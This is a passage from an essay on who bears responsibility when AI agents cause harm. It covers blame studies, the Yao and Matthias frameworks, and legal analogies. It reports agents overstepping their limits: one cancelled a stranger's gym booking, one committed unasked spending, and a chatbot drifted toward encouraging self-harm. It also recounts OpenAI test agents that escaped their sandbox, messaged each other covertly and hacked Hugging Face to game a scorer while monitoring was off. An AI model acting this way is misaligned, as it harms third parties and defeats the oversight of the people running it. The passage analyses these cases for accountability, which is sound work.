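Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case with the same structure. In their first study, 50 members of the public from the UK and the US read about a user who tells an AI system to generate money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI each caused the losses, were to blame for them and could have foreseen them. The AI scored higher on all three: 80 to the user's 42 for cause, 78 to 45 for blame, and 68 to 38 for foreseeability.

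The second study recruited 159 people and varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the means. (The reported group sizes add up to 162, but this small discrepancy shouldn't affect the pattern.) One group read that the user had told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. Another read the original story. A third group read that the AI also chose the goal, after working out that money would increase its influence in society.

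| Who chose what | Cause (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Foreseeability (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

The top two rows appear to show the intervening-act principle. When the AI chose the illegal means, participants shifted most of the blame to it, and the user's rating fell from 87 to 50. But 50 is still a lot of blame for someone who only asked for money. Participants rated the AI and the user on separate scales, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the user less. On average, they seem to have thought that the AI's choice reduced the user's responsibility but didn't end it.

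In the bottom two rows, participants blamed the user about as much when the AI invented the goal as when the user set it. This is odd, because if setting the objective were what made people responsible, the user's rating should have dropped. Perhaps participants blamed the user for running such a system at all, which would fit the idea that responsibility comes from exposing others to a risk. Or they may not have known what to say and chosen something near the middle. Participants also disagreed a lot. In the first study, the standard deviation of the user's blame ratings was 35 points, so many participants must have been well away from the average of 45.

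Further experiments suggest that people judge an AI's choices differently from a human's. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause, even where the human and the AI had done the same thing. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

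These results help predict how jurors might react. Carro and Lagnado make a stronger case for their relevance by arguing that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, as Hart and Honoré thought. If so, evidence about common sense is evidence about how the law will probably develop, but it is much weaker evidence about who is really to blame. Participants gave the AI a blame score of more than 70 whenever it chose the means. If present systems can't be to blame for anything, then either most of these people were mistaken or they were using "blame" loosely, as one might blame the brakes for a crash, and the ratings don't show which.

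How the researchers described the system may also matter. Soh argues in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* that opposing views about liability for AI depend partly on how people conceptualise AI systems. A story in which the AI "independently" decides to rob a bank already presents it as a character. Participants might have answered differently if they had read that the developer's software produced a sequence of commands, some of which were illegal. All the stories also concerned hacked bank accounts, and in the ones where the AI chose the hacking, the user had no warning that it might, so the results don't show how people would judge a user who had some warning.

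### Three ways of working with an agent

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) looks instead at how the person and the agent divided up the planning. It starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of plans. A plan commits a person to an end, rules out conflicting options and guides the choice of further steps. For Bratman, when two people act together, each intends that they do so through the other's contribution, they adjust to one another, they stay committed, and they both know all of this. Yao argues that AI agents imitate these conditions, without claiming that they meet them. The imitation is good enough that users trust the agents and stop checking, and the harm happens where it fails.

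Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In pure tool use, the person controls each step and decides what to do with the output. A search engine is an example, and the ordinary law on defective products covers it.
- In collaborative planning, one side sets the direction and the other fills in the rest. Usually the person sets the objective and the agent works out the steps. It can also be the other way round, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
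- In autonomous drift, the agent changes what it is pursuing without checking with the user. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm, although nobody asked it to.

Yao applies a test from the law of hiring to collaborative planning in which the person sets the objective. Someone who controls how a worker does the job is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, while someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. In a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao argues that a general request like his shouldn't authorise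 a commitment of that size, and that liability may fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make one without confirmation. A user who had knowingly given it blanket authority to spend would share the fault.

Drift is like what lawyers call a frolic, when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes and the employer is no longer liable. By analogy, Yao thinks drift ends the user's liability completely and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

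This framework is good at separating an agent that chooses a bad route to the user's objective from one that has stopped pursuing it. The contractor analogy is less convincing. It makes people less responsible the less they specify, which is a worrying incentive because people in the die-roll experiments readily cheated once they could set a vague goal. The rule about contractors is also tolerable largely because the injured person can sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money and can't appear in court, so Yao has to redirect the claim to the developer or deployer. That works for a company's product, but less well when the user installed free software at home, connected it to a model and chose the permissions, because then the user is the deployer.

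Yao does not argue that autonomy excuses everyone, and notes that a California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

### The gym waitlist

In a reported case from Australia in April 2026, Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, used OpenClaw with the model Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. The agent found that it could book him in well beyond the gym's normal limit. He was fourth on the waitlist for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes part of the message from a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC: "So you’ve moved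 from #4 to #3 already". Bird asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

The evidence is thinner than the coverage suggests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists only two reports, the ABC's and Bird's own blog post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. The post says the agent could cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waitlist, but not that it did. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that the booking software company told the ABC it did not discuss specific security matters. Press.lv's *«Он хотел помочь». ИИ-агент взломал сайт фитнес-клуба* reports, in Russian, that Bird declined an interview with the BBC and has deleted his post. Nobody has publicly identified the member who lost the place. The story is technically plausible, but the cancellation seems to rest on what Bird told or showed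 one broadcaster, and his employer sells AI. The reported facts are still detailed enough to analyze.

Yao classifies a harmful step by asking four questions that a court could answer from the agent's logs. Did a person set an objective? Was the harmful step a means to that objective, connected to it by a chain of sub-goals or actions? Did the agent's permissions cover the step? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting a third party or doing something irreversible? Bird set an objective, and removing the person in first place served it by moving Bird up one place. He had permitted the agent to book classes for him, but not to cancel other people's bookings. The cancellation affected a stranger, could not be undone and went ahead without his approval. Under Yao's rule, an unauthorised means that still serves the objective counts as collaborative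 planning, so Bird is responsible only to the extent that he controlled or approved the means, or was careless himself.

However, Yao's definition of drift also covers an agent that "initiates unvetted tool calls" without checking with the user, which is what happened here. If the case is drift, Bird has no liability. The four questions are more precise than the definition and give the better answer. The agent never stopped trying to get Bird into a class, but it wrongly treated a question about what was possible as permission to try it on somebody.

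Bird looks unlikely to face criminal liability. The offences that might apply include unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data, which AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists among Australia's main computer crimes. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, a prosecutor would have to prove that Bird knew the access or change was unauthorised, and there are no reports of charges. He says he never meant to cancel anyone's place, and the innocent agent doctrine can't make up for a lack of intention.

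His case is weaker on foreseeability. Moving from fourth to first on the waitlist meant going ahead of three other people. He didn't foresee the missing check on cancellations, but harm of roughly that kind was part of his request. He might answer that he was hoping for a legitimate route, such as a priority option for certain members, and that losing one's place entirely is worse than slipping down by one. That would be a fair answer if this had been his first request. But the agent had already told him that it had found a way round the gym's booking limit, so he had some warning that it might work around the booking system's rules again.

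The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the case. ASD (2026) warns that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended, and advises people to review and approve what agents do, particularly where other users are involved. A notice from August can't show what Bird should have known in April, though it will make it harder for the next person to use the same excuse. But Bird's own agent had already warned him, and he could have asked it to find out whether moving up was possible and to change nothing until he replied.

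## What do comparisons with a boulder, a dog, a child and an employee show?

Arguments about cases like Bird's often rely on a comparison. Someone who starts a boulder rolling is responsible if it goes through a roof, and some people argue that giving an agent an objective is similar. Others compare the agent to a small child who pulls the tablecloth in a restaurant, where the parents have to deal with the broken glasses even though nobody told the child to do it. Agents are also compared to dogs and employees. People who make these comparisons reject what Herbosch calls technological exceptionalism, the assumption that AI is too disruptive for existing rules. But each comparison works only if agents share the feature that makes somebody responsible in the familiar case, and that feature differs between comparisons.

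### The boulder

A boulder has no goals, so nobody would blame it for the damage it does. Suppose a hiker levers one off a ledge for fun and it smashes a roof in the village below. The hiker caused the damage, and how much we blame them depends on whether they knew about the village or should have looked. If they had checked the slope and the boulder hit a gas pipe that no map showed, they would have a decent excuse for the explosion. So even in the boulder case, people are responsible only for what they could have foreseen.

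The comparison also leaves out what makes agents useful, which is that they can find another way to a goal when the first is blocked. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if somebody puts a card in the way, they press against it forever instead of going round it. Romeo heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. His end is fixed, and he will change his path as often as he needs to. James took this as the mark of a mind. Whether it is one is a further question about what agency is, but an AI agent that meets a locked file at least behaves much more like Romeo than like the filings.

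The hiker can look down the slope to see where the boulder might go, because the slope limits its path, and a thick enough wall would protect the village. Alice couldn't rely on limits like these, because when the maintenance outage blocked her agent's route to her card details, the agent went around it through the cloud provider's servers. A careful person who starts an agent has to consider everything within its reach, not only the most likely route. When that reach is wide, any particular harm is harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that there will be some harm.

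Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’ results in a website breach* (2026), a column about an agent that breached the security of Australia's Medicare system, goes further. It argues that people give a program a task so that it will get round obstacles, and that the program will treat guardrails as more obstacles. The bank's spending limit and the plain prohibition in the die-roll experiments show that this claim is too strong. But a barrier designed only to block a known route works poorly against an agent that looks for another route.

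### Chrysippus's cylinder

An ancient example of a rolling stone fits AI agents better than the boulder does. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything. His critics objected that nobody would then deserve blame, since fate makes criminals commit their crimes. Gellius reports his reply in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), a Roman miscellany of the second century AD. If you push a cylindrical stone on a steep slope, you start its descent, but it soon speeds on because of its shape and its tendency to roll. In the same way, fate supplies the push, but a person's own will and character determine what they do next.

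Cicero's *On Fate* reports that Chrysippus distinguished "perfect and principal" causes from "auxiliary and proximate" ones. For Chrysippus, what a person sees or hears is only an auxiliary cause of what they do. It prompts them, as the push starts the stone moving, but whether they go along with it depends on their own nature. The stone's motion likewise depends on its shape, since a cube given the same push would slide a little and stop.

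For an AI agent, the user's instruction is the push and the developer's training provides most of the shape. The same instruction, "Get me into that class", might lead one model to send an apologetic message about an outage and another to break into a server. Investigators could test how much the shape mattered by giving Alice's instruction and the same outage to several other agents. If nearly all of them stopped, the problem would be mainly in the shape of Alice's agent, and the developer would have more to explain. If nearly all of them broke in, Alice still wouldn't be to blame unless ordinary users knew that agents do this, but anyone selling agents should have known. Users can also supply some of the shape, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with the personality file, though the operator then left the agent free to change it.

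Chrysippus used his cylinder, which stands for the wrongdoer, to make a quite different point, that wrongdoers are to blame even though something else set them in motion. According to Gellius, he said this even of people whose minds fate had made rough and ignorant. If he was right about people, being shaped by others is not enough to excuse an agent. A stone still wouldn't be blameworthy, because it doesn't assent to anything. Whether an agent's dispositions could be its own in the way he meant is a hard question. Cicero thought Chrysippus never resolved the difficulty even for humans.

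### When dangerous things escape

English law has a rule for inanimate things that escape from their owner's land, which comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*. A Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly, and when the reservoir filled, the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule, someone who brings a thing onto their land for their own purposes and keeps it there, when it is likely to do harm if it escapes, must pay for the damage if it does escape. The Lords confined this to unusual uses of land.

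The moral idea applies well to AI agents. The mill owner wanted the reservoir and his neighbour had no say in it, so it seems fair that the owner should pay for its failure. The closest parallel so far is an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security test reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The rule has little legal use here. It protects neighbouring land, so it would not help a person whose documents leaked from a server. English courts now require the kind of damage to have been foreseeable, and Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into ordinary negligence in 1994. The rule also applies only to things likely to do mischief, and people disagree about whether that includes an assistant that books gym classes.

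### The dog

A dog may fetch because its owner trained it to, but it also has goals that nobody gave it, such as chasing the postman. It doesn't understand why chasing postmen is wrong, and people treat dangerous dogs accordingly. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that people may put down an aggressive dog, but not to punish it. The comparison has also been used for the opposite purpose. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, disputes an analogy between dogs and machines that the philosopher John Sullins drew in his paper on when a robot is a moral agent.

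SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compares companies that run AI agents to dog owners. If a dog bites someone, the owner is at fault for neither training it nor keeping it away from people. It is no excuse that the dog had never done this before, because the owner should have seen it in more situations. The article likens agents to the Belgian Malinois, a high-energy working breed. An owner who has kept a golden retriever behind a four-foot fence for years needs a new fence for a Malinois. Likewise, a company that chose permissions for a weaker model needs new ones for a more capable model.

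On the legal point, SecureWorld is right in some places and wrong in others. The traditional common law has two rules:

- Someone who keeps a wild animal, such as a wolf, is liable for the injuries it causes even if they took every care.
- Someone who keeps a domestic animal is liable on that strict basis only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous. Otherwise the injured person has to prove carelessness.

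People sometimes call the second rule "one free bite", although an owner can learn that a dog is dangerous before it bites anybody. Under this rule, "it's never done that before" is a partial excuse. California and many other US states have abolished the excuse by statute, so the owner is liable for the first bite too.

Under the traditional rule, Bird could no longer claim a free bite once his agent told him that it could get round the gym's booking limit. Evidence of this kind also applies more widely to agents than to dogs. One spaniel's bite is little evidence about other spaniels, but thousands of people may run copies of the same model, so if one copy breaks into a booking system, that is evidence about all of them. The developer is usually the first to have this evidence.

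The Australian law professor Jeannie Paterson holds people who deploy AI agents to something like a dog owner's standard. Digi24's *Primul incident de hacking automatizat din Australia ridică o întrebare*, relaying The Guardian in Romanian, reports her view that anyone who deploys an agent is responsible for the harm it does to others. She adds that the harm was foreseeable even if the deployer did not intend it. Her first statement sounds like the rule for wolves, which applies even when the harm was unforeseeable, but her reason is closer to negligence, which requires foreseeable harm. The two rules would give different results for a user whose agent had never shown any sign of trouble.

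### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have turned the comparison with a dog into a scheme for sorting AI systems, the "canine agentic framework". In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock names two factors, dangerousness and domesticity. Dangerousness is how much harm the system could do, which rises sharply if it has access to money. Domesticity is the system's relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* traces the scheme to medieval English law, under which people tolerated foxes but set out to exterminate wolves.

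| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Examples from the two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An airline's chatbot that offers a discount the airline won't honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military systems, self-driving vehicles, software that ranks emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | The agent that attacked a volunteer after he rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet and answers to nobody |

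The scheme is useful because it separates how dangerous an agent is from the question of whom to sue. However, its category of domesticity conflates having an owner with obeying one. A dog that ignores every command still has an owner. If the operator's statement about MJ Rathbun is true, that agent was a dog with no identified owner rather than a fox, because somebody had set it up and was receiving its reports. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents are now known to have been OpenAI's. Although they were dangerous and out of control, they had a wealthy owner.

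Weinstock's claim that there is no one to sue if a wolf bites you is true of a wolf in a forest. But if the wolf came from a private zoo, the common law treats the zoo's owner more strictly than any dog owner. So the more an AI agent resembles a wolf, the stronger the case against whoever built or released it, if anyone can find them.

Weinstock doubts that this will always be possible. He accepts that if his agent creates another agent, he is responsible for both, but he expects systems with thousands of layers in which nobody can connect cause and effect. He also describes strays, which are agents that keep running after they have finished their tasks. England's Animals Act 1971 has a good answer for strays. Under the Act, someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes the keeper. A similar rule for agents would give people a reason to switch them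 off when they are done.

To make owners easier to find, Weinstock suggests digital collars, standard data that identify an agent's owner and what the agent may do. A bank's website could turn away any agent without one. This would work well for agents that enter a system the normal way, but less well for those that break in through a security flaw, which is when the victim most needs to know who the owner is. SecureWorld notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible.

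### The child in the restaurant

A four-year-old in a restaurant also has goals of her own. She wants the bread on the next table and, on her way to it, trips a waiter carrying soup. Her parents didn't give her that goal or want any of this, but the other diners will still expect them to apologise and take hold of her. The parents are answerable because they brought her and are the ones who can restrain her.

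Common-law courts, however, don't generally make parents liable for what their children do merely because they are the parents. The injured waiter would have to show that the parents were careless, for instance by letting their daughter run around near the kitchen for half an hour. Some other countries are stricter. French law makes parents liable for their young children's acts without proof of fault, and German courts presume that parents supervised badly unless they can show otherwise.

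*Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955) shows that the carelessness may lie with an institution rather than with the person supervising. A nursery teacher left two children alone for a few minutes and stopped to bandage another child who was injured. One of the two, a boy of about four, wandered out of the school onto a busy road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. The House of Lords did not blame the teacher, who had a good reason for her absence. It held the council liable because a small child should not have been able to get onto the road so easily. Alice resembles the teacher, and the company that sold her the assistant resembles the council, because it was responsible for the safeguards.

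Two English cases about boys with guns show that an instruction is a defence only when the person giving it has good reason to expect obedience. In *Donaldson v McNiven* (1952), a father let his thirteen-year-old have an air rifle on condition that he never fired it outside the house. The boy broke the rule and injured a small child's eye, but the father was not liable because he had taken reasonable care. In *Newton v Edgerley* (1959), a father forbade his twelve-year-old to take a shotgun off the family farm, but the boy took it out with friends and one of them was hurt. The father was liable because he should have expected the boy to give in to temptation, and so should also have taught him how to handle a gun around other people. Similarly, a user who has watched an agent follow the rule "ask me first" for months is in a better position than one who gave it that rule yesterday.

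Parents have to do less as a child grows up. Nobody expects them to hold a fifteen-year-old's hand in a restaurant, and if she hurts someone, a court can judge her own conduct by what one would expect of an ordinary fifteen-year-old. Swissnex's *Mindset Matters* reports that AI engineers now talk about giving agents freedom in similar stages: first the sandbox under constant watch, then the end of the block, the neighbour's house and eventually a sleepover. This is a sensible way to find out what an agent does. But unlike a child, an agent can have its model replaced overnight, and its good record then belongs partly to the old model. A good record also isn't the same as understanding why one should behave well. Parents are waiting for that understanding, and it could eventually justify treating someone as an adult.

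The comparison with a child may lead us to hold people who run agents less responsible than we should. Courts have a reason to be lenient with parents, because children have to go out among strangers in order to grow up, and everybody was once a child. Nobody has a similar duty to bring up an agent. Parents also have limited influence over a child's character and can't test the child's behavior thousands of times before a real situation, while a developer can do something close to that with an agent.

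### The employee

Employees understand both instructions and moral reasons. Companies invite the comparison with employees when they advertise agents as digital workers. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, drew the legal analogy with *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Under this doctrine, if an employee wrongs someone in the course of the job, the employer has to pay even if the employer was not careless. The employee is liable too, though the employer usually has more money.

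An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival bus and caused an accident. The company was liable because he was doing the job it employed him to do, though in a way it had prohibited.

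The child and the employee comparisons lead to opposite verdicts on Alice, who told her agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. A reasonable instruction like that may be enough to clear her if she is like the father with the air rifle, but it makes no difference if she is like the bus company. The agent is the same in either case, so the choice between the comparisons has to depend on facts about Alice. Employers pay because they run a business for profit, put other people at risk by doing so, and can cover the cost through prices and insurance. All of these reasons apply to a company that sends agents out to deal with the public, but none applies to someone booking herself an exercise class, so the employee comparison is much more convincing for companies than for Alice.

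Even for companies, the doctrine doesn't apply as it stands, because the employee must first have committed a legal wrong. An AI agent can't commit one, since it isn't a legal person. *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of this part of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) also starts from the Restatements in analysing language-model agents. The lawyers Daniel Gervais and John Nay think the obstacle is smaller than it looks. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they separate the question of whether something is a legal person (status) from the question of whose conduct the law takes an act to be (attribution). A court could then treat the agent's actions as the company's conduct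 without deciding whether the agent is a legal person. This seems workable, but the court would have to adopt it as a new rule.

The limit of the employer's liability depends on the employee's purposes. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against the company. Morrisons had given him the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues to pass to its outside auditors, and in 2014 he published them. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable to those colleagues, because Skelton had been pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

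Alice's agent did nothing like this, since it broke into the server to get her into her class. More generally, an agent without purposes of its own can't abandon the job to pursue them. It can only do the job badly, and employers are liable for bad work. This is a problem for Yao's comparison of drift to an employee's frolic. A companion chatbot that slides into encouraging self-harm has stopped doing what its user wanted, but Yao needs a further argument to show that it was doing something *it* wanted. Without that argument, the drift looks more like a defect. The developer may well be liable for a defect, but that liability wouldn't depend on the analogy with employees.

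### Being in charge

| | Goals of its own | Grasp of moral reasons | Who answers | On what standard | What ends that responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | None | None | Whoever set it rolling | Carelessness; strict for some dangerous things that escape | The harm was of a kind nobody could foresee |
| Dog | Yes | None | The keeper | Strict if the keeper knew of the danger, and under some statutes for every bite; otherwise carelessness | Another person becomes the keeper |
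| Child | Yes | Partial and growing | Whoever is supervising; an older child as well | The supervisor's own carelessness, in common-law countries | Reasonable supervision; the child grows up |
| Employee | Yes | Full | The employer and the employee | Strict for the employer, once the employee has done wrong | The employee acts for private purposes |

One premise of the argument for holding the objective-setter responsible was that an agent has no goals of its own. Dogs and small children have goals of their own, yet when they cause damage, the people in charge of them are still responsible. So proof that an agent's goals were its own would not by itself release the person running it from responsibility. That person might need to take more precautions, just as a dog that wants to get out needs a better fence than one that doesn't.

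But dog owners and parents are responsible even for acts they didn't ask for, because they put others in contact with a creature that can't govern itself and were in a position to hold it back. If agents are like dogs and children, the responsible person is whoever is in charge of the agent, and that is often not the person who typed the request. A customer who gives a task to an agent on a company's website can't see its permissions, read its logs or stop it, so she is more like someone who asks another person's child to pass the salt than like the child's parent.

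Skelton's private purposes released his employer from liability. A dog that bites a postman also acts for its own purposes, but no court has excused an owner for that reason. The difference is that Skelton knew what he was doing and why it was wrong, and he could answer for it himself, which he did by going to prison. An agent that had its own goals but could not answer for them would leave its keeper in the same position as the dog's owner.

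## Can an AI agent cause harm for which no person is responsible?

Suppose a dog's keeper has trained it well and keeps it behind a solid fence. A storm brings the fence down, and the dog gets out and bites a cyclist. The keeper should apologise and may have to pay, but it is hard to say that anyone is to blame. Some philosophers expect AI agents to cause many harms like this, including very serious ones, because people will hand over decisions to systems they can't predict. Such a case is usually called a responsibility gap, meaning that someone seemingly ought to be held responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

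### Machines that learn on the job

The name comes from a paper about lifts, toy dogs and Mars rovers. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
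3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast or has more information than they do.
4. So for some of what the machine does, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust to the building's traffic patterns as they learn them. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't program that behaviour and couldn't have predicted it. It isn't a defect in the usual sense either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thinks modern societies can't do without such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

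The argument depends on how precisely people must be able to predict a harm to be responsible for it. Matthias considers the objection that a manufacturer can know how often its lifts will fail without knowing when, but he dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Yet people can be careless without being able to predict the particular accident. An airline that knows one in a thousand of its doors has a bad latch is to blame if it flies the planes, even though it can't predict which door will open. The judges in the case of the boy and the paraffin lamp likewise asked only whether that kind of harm was foreseeable.

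The remaining cases are harms of a kind nobody could foresee and harms that happened although everyone took reasonable care. Matthias accepts that ordinary machines also cause such harms. He says that if a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He therefore needs to explain why the loss is more troubling when the rover steered itself.

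### The robot that bombs prisoners

A lost rover wrongs nobody. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose a case that would plainly be a crime if a human had done it. An aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial:

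- The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow objects that this treats a weapon that chooses its own targets as if it were merely inaccurate. The officer's orders influence the weapon's choice but don't determine it.
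- The machine itself could be responsible only if it made sense to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. It would have to be the kind of suffering we would regret having caused if the machine turned out to be innocent. He thought that no weapon in existence or on the drawing board came close.

Sparrow combines this with the principle that someone must be able to take responsibility for each killing in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. An army that uses such weapons must either hold nobody responsible, which wrongs the dead, or hold the officer responsible anyway, which wrongs the officer. He concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

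The weakest premise is that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Someone who hires a contract killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer acts autonomously. Sparrow might say that the premise holds for something between a tool and a moral agent. His example is a child soldier, who is independent enough that commanders don't control him but too young to be responsible himself. But people do blame the commanders. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. Sparrow could reply that the conviction was for recruiting and using the children, not for each person they killed. That is true, so there may be some harm for which nobody is held responsible even when a commander goes to prison, but the commander is still responsible for much of it.

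A different argument supports Sparrow's conclusion better. Suppose the weapon had always spared surrendering soldiers in years of realistic tests. The officer would then have a good excuse, because he could not reasonably have known that it would bomb the prisoners. The excuse would be just as good if a short circuit had caused the bombing, so the machine's autonomy matters less to the argument than Sparrow thinks.

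### Blame, answers and money

Matthias and Sparrow write mostly about blame, which can be missing when other kinds of responsibility are not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain what happened to those who ask. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis, for example, may be unable to give the patient the reasons for it.
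- A public accountability gap is the same problem for officials, who owe explanations to citizens. Private contractors that supplied welfare software to some US states could not or would not say why it had made mistakes.
- An active responsibility gap exists before any harm happens. The people who build or use a system don't realise that preventing harm is their job, or they lack the skill or motivation to do it.

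This list leaves out compensation, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat it as one of the purposes of blame. Strict liability can compensate victims when nobody was at fault, and blaming someone may not get victims compensated if that person is anonymous or broke.

Injured people may also want punishment rather than money. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher argued that people who suffer a serious harm look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look to the robots and to whoever made or ran them. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and often the humans won't deserve it either, at least not for what the robot did, so the desire to punish has no proper target. Danaher worried that people would choose scapegoats or lose trust in the law, although he noted that opponents of retribution might see an opportunity.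 His premise about psychology fits Carro and Lagnado's finding that people readily blamed an AI that chose to hack bank accounts.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these ideas because much about it is public. Most of the facts come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the accompanying technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

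OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. It gave each agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asked it to exploit that weakness and bring back some data as proof. It left off the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

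Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and took login details, some internal data and four private collections of code. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on when another agent posted a go-ahead. Some refused to take part. Much of the effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

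OpenAI had warnings. According to its technical report, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a run of the same hacking test, in which agents were again using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which investigators found had been thoroughly compromised. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

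OpenAI later accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". It said that its monitoring software, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also accepted that there had been early signs. The blog post says that, with hindsight, some of these "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says "could have". By writing "should have", OpenAI comes closer to admitting that somebody fell short, rather than only that the company had some control.

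### Who could have stopped it?

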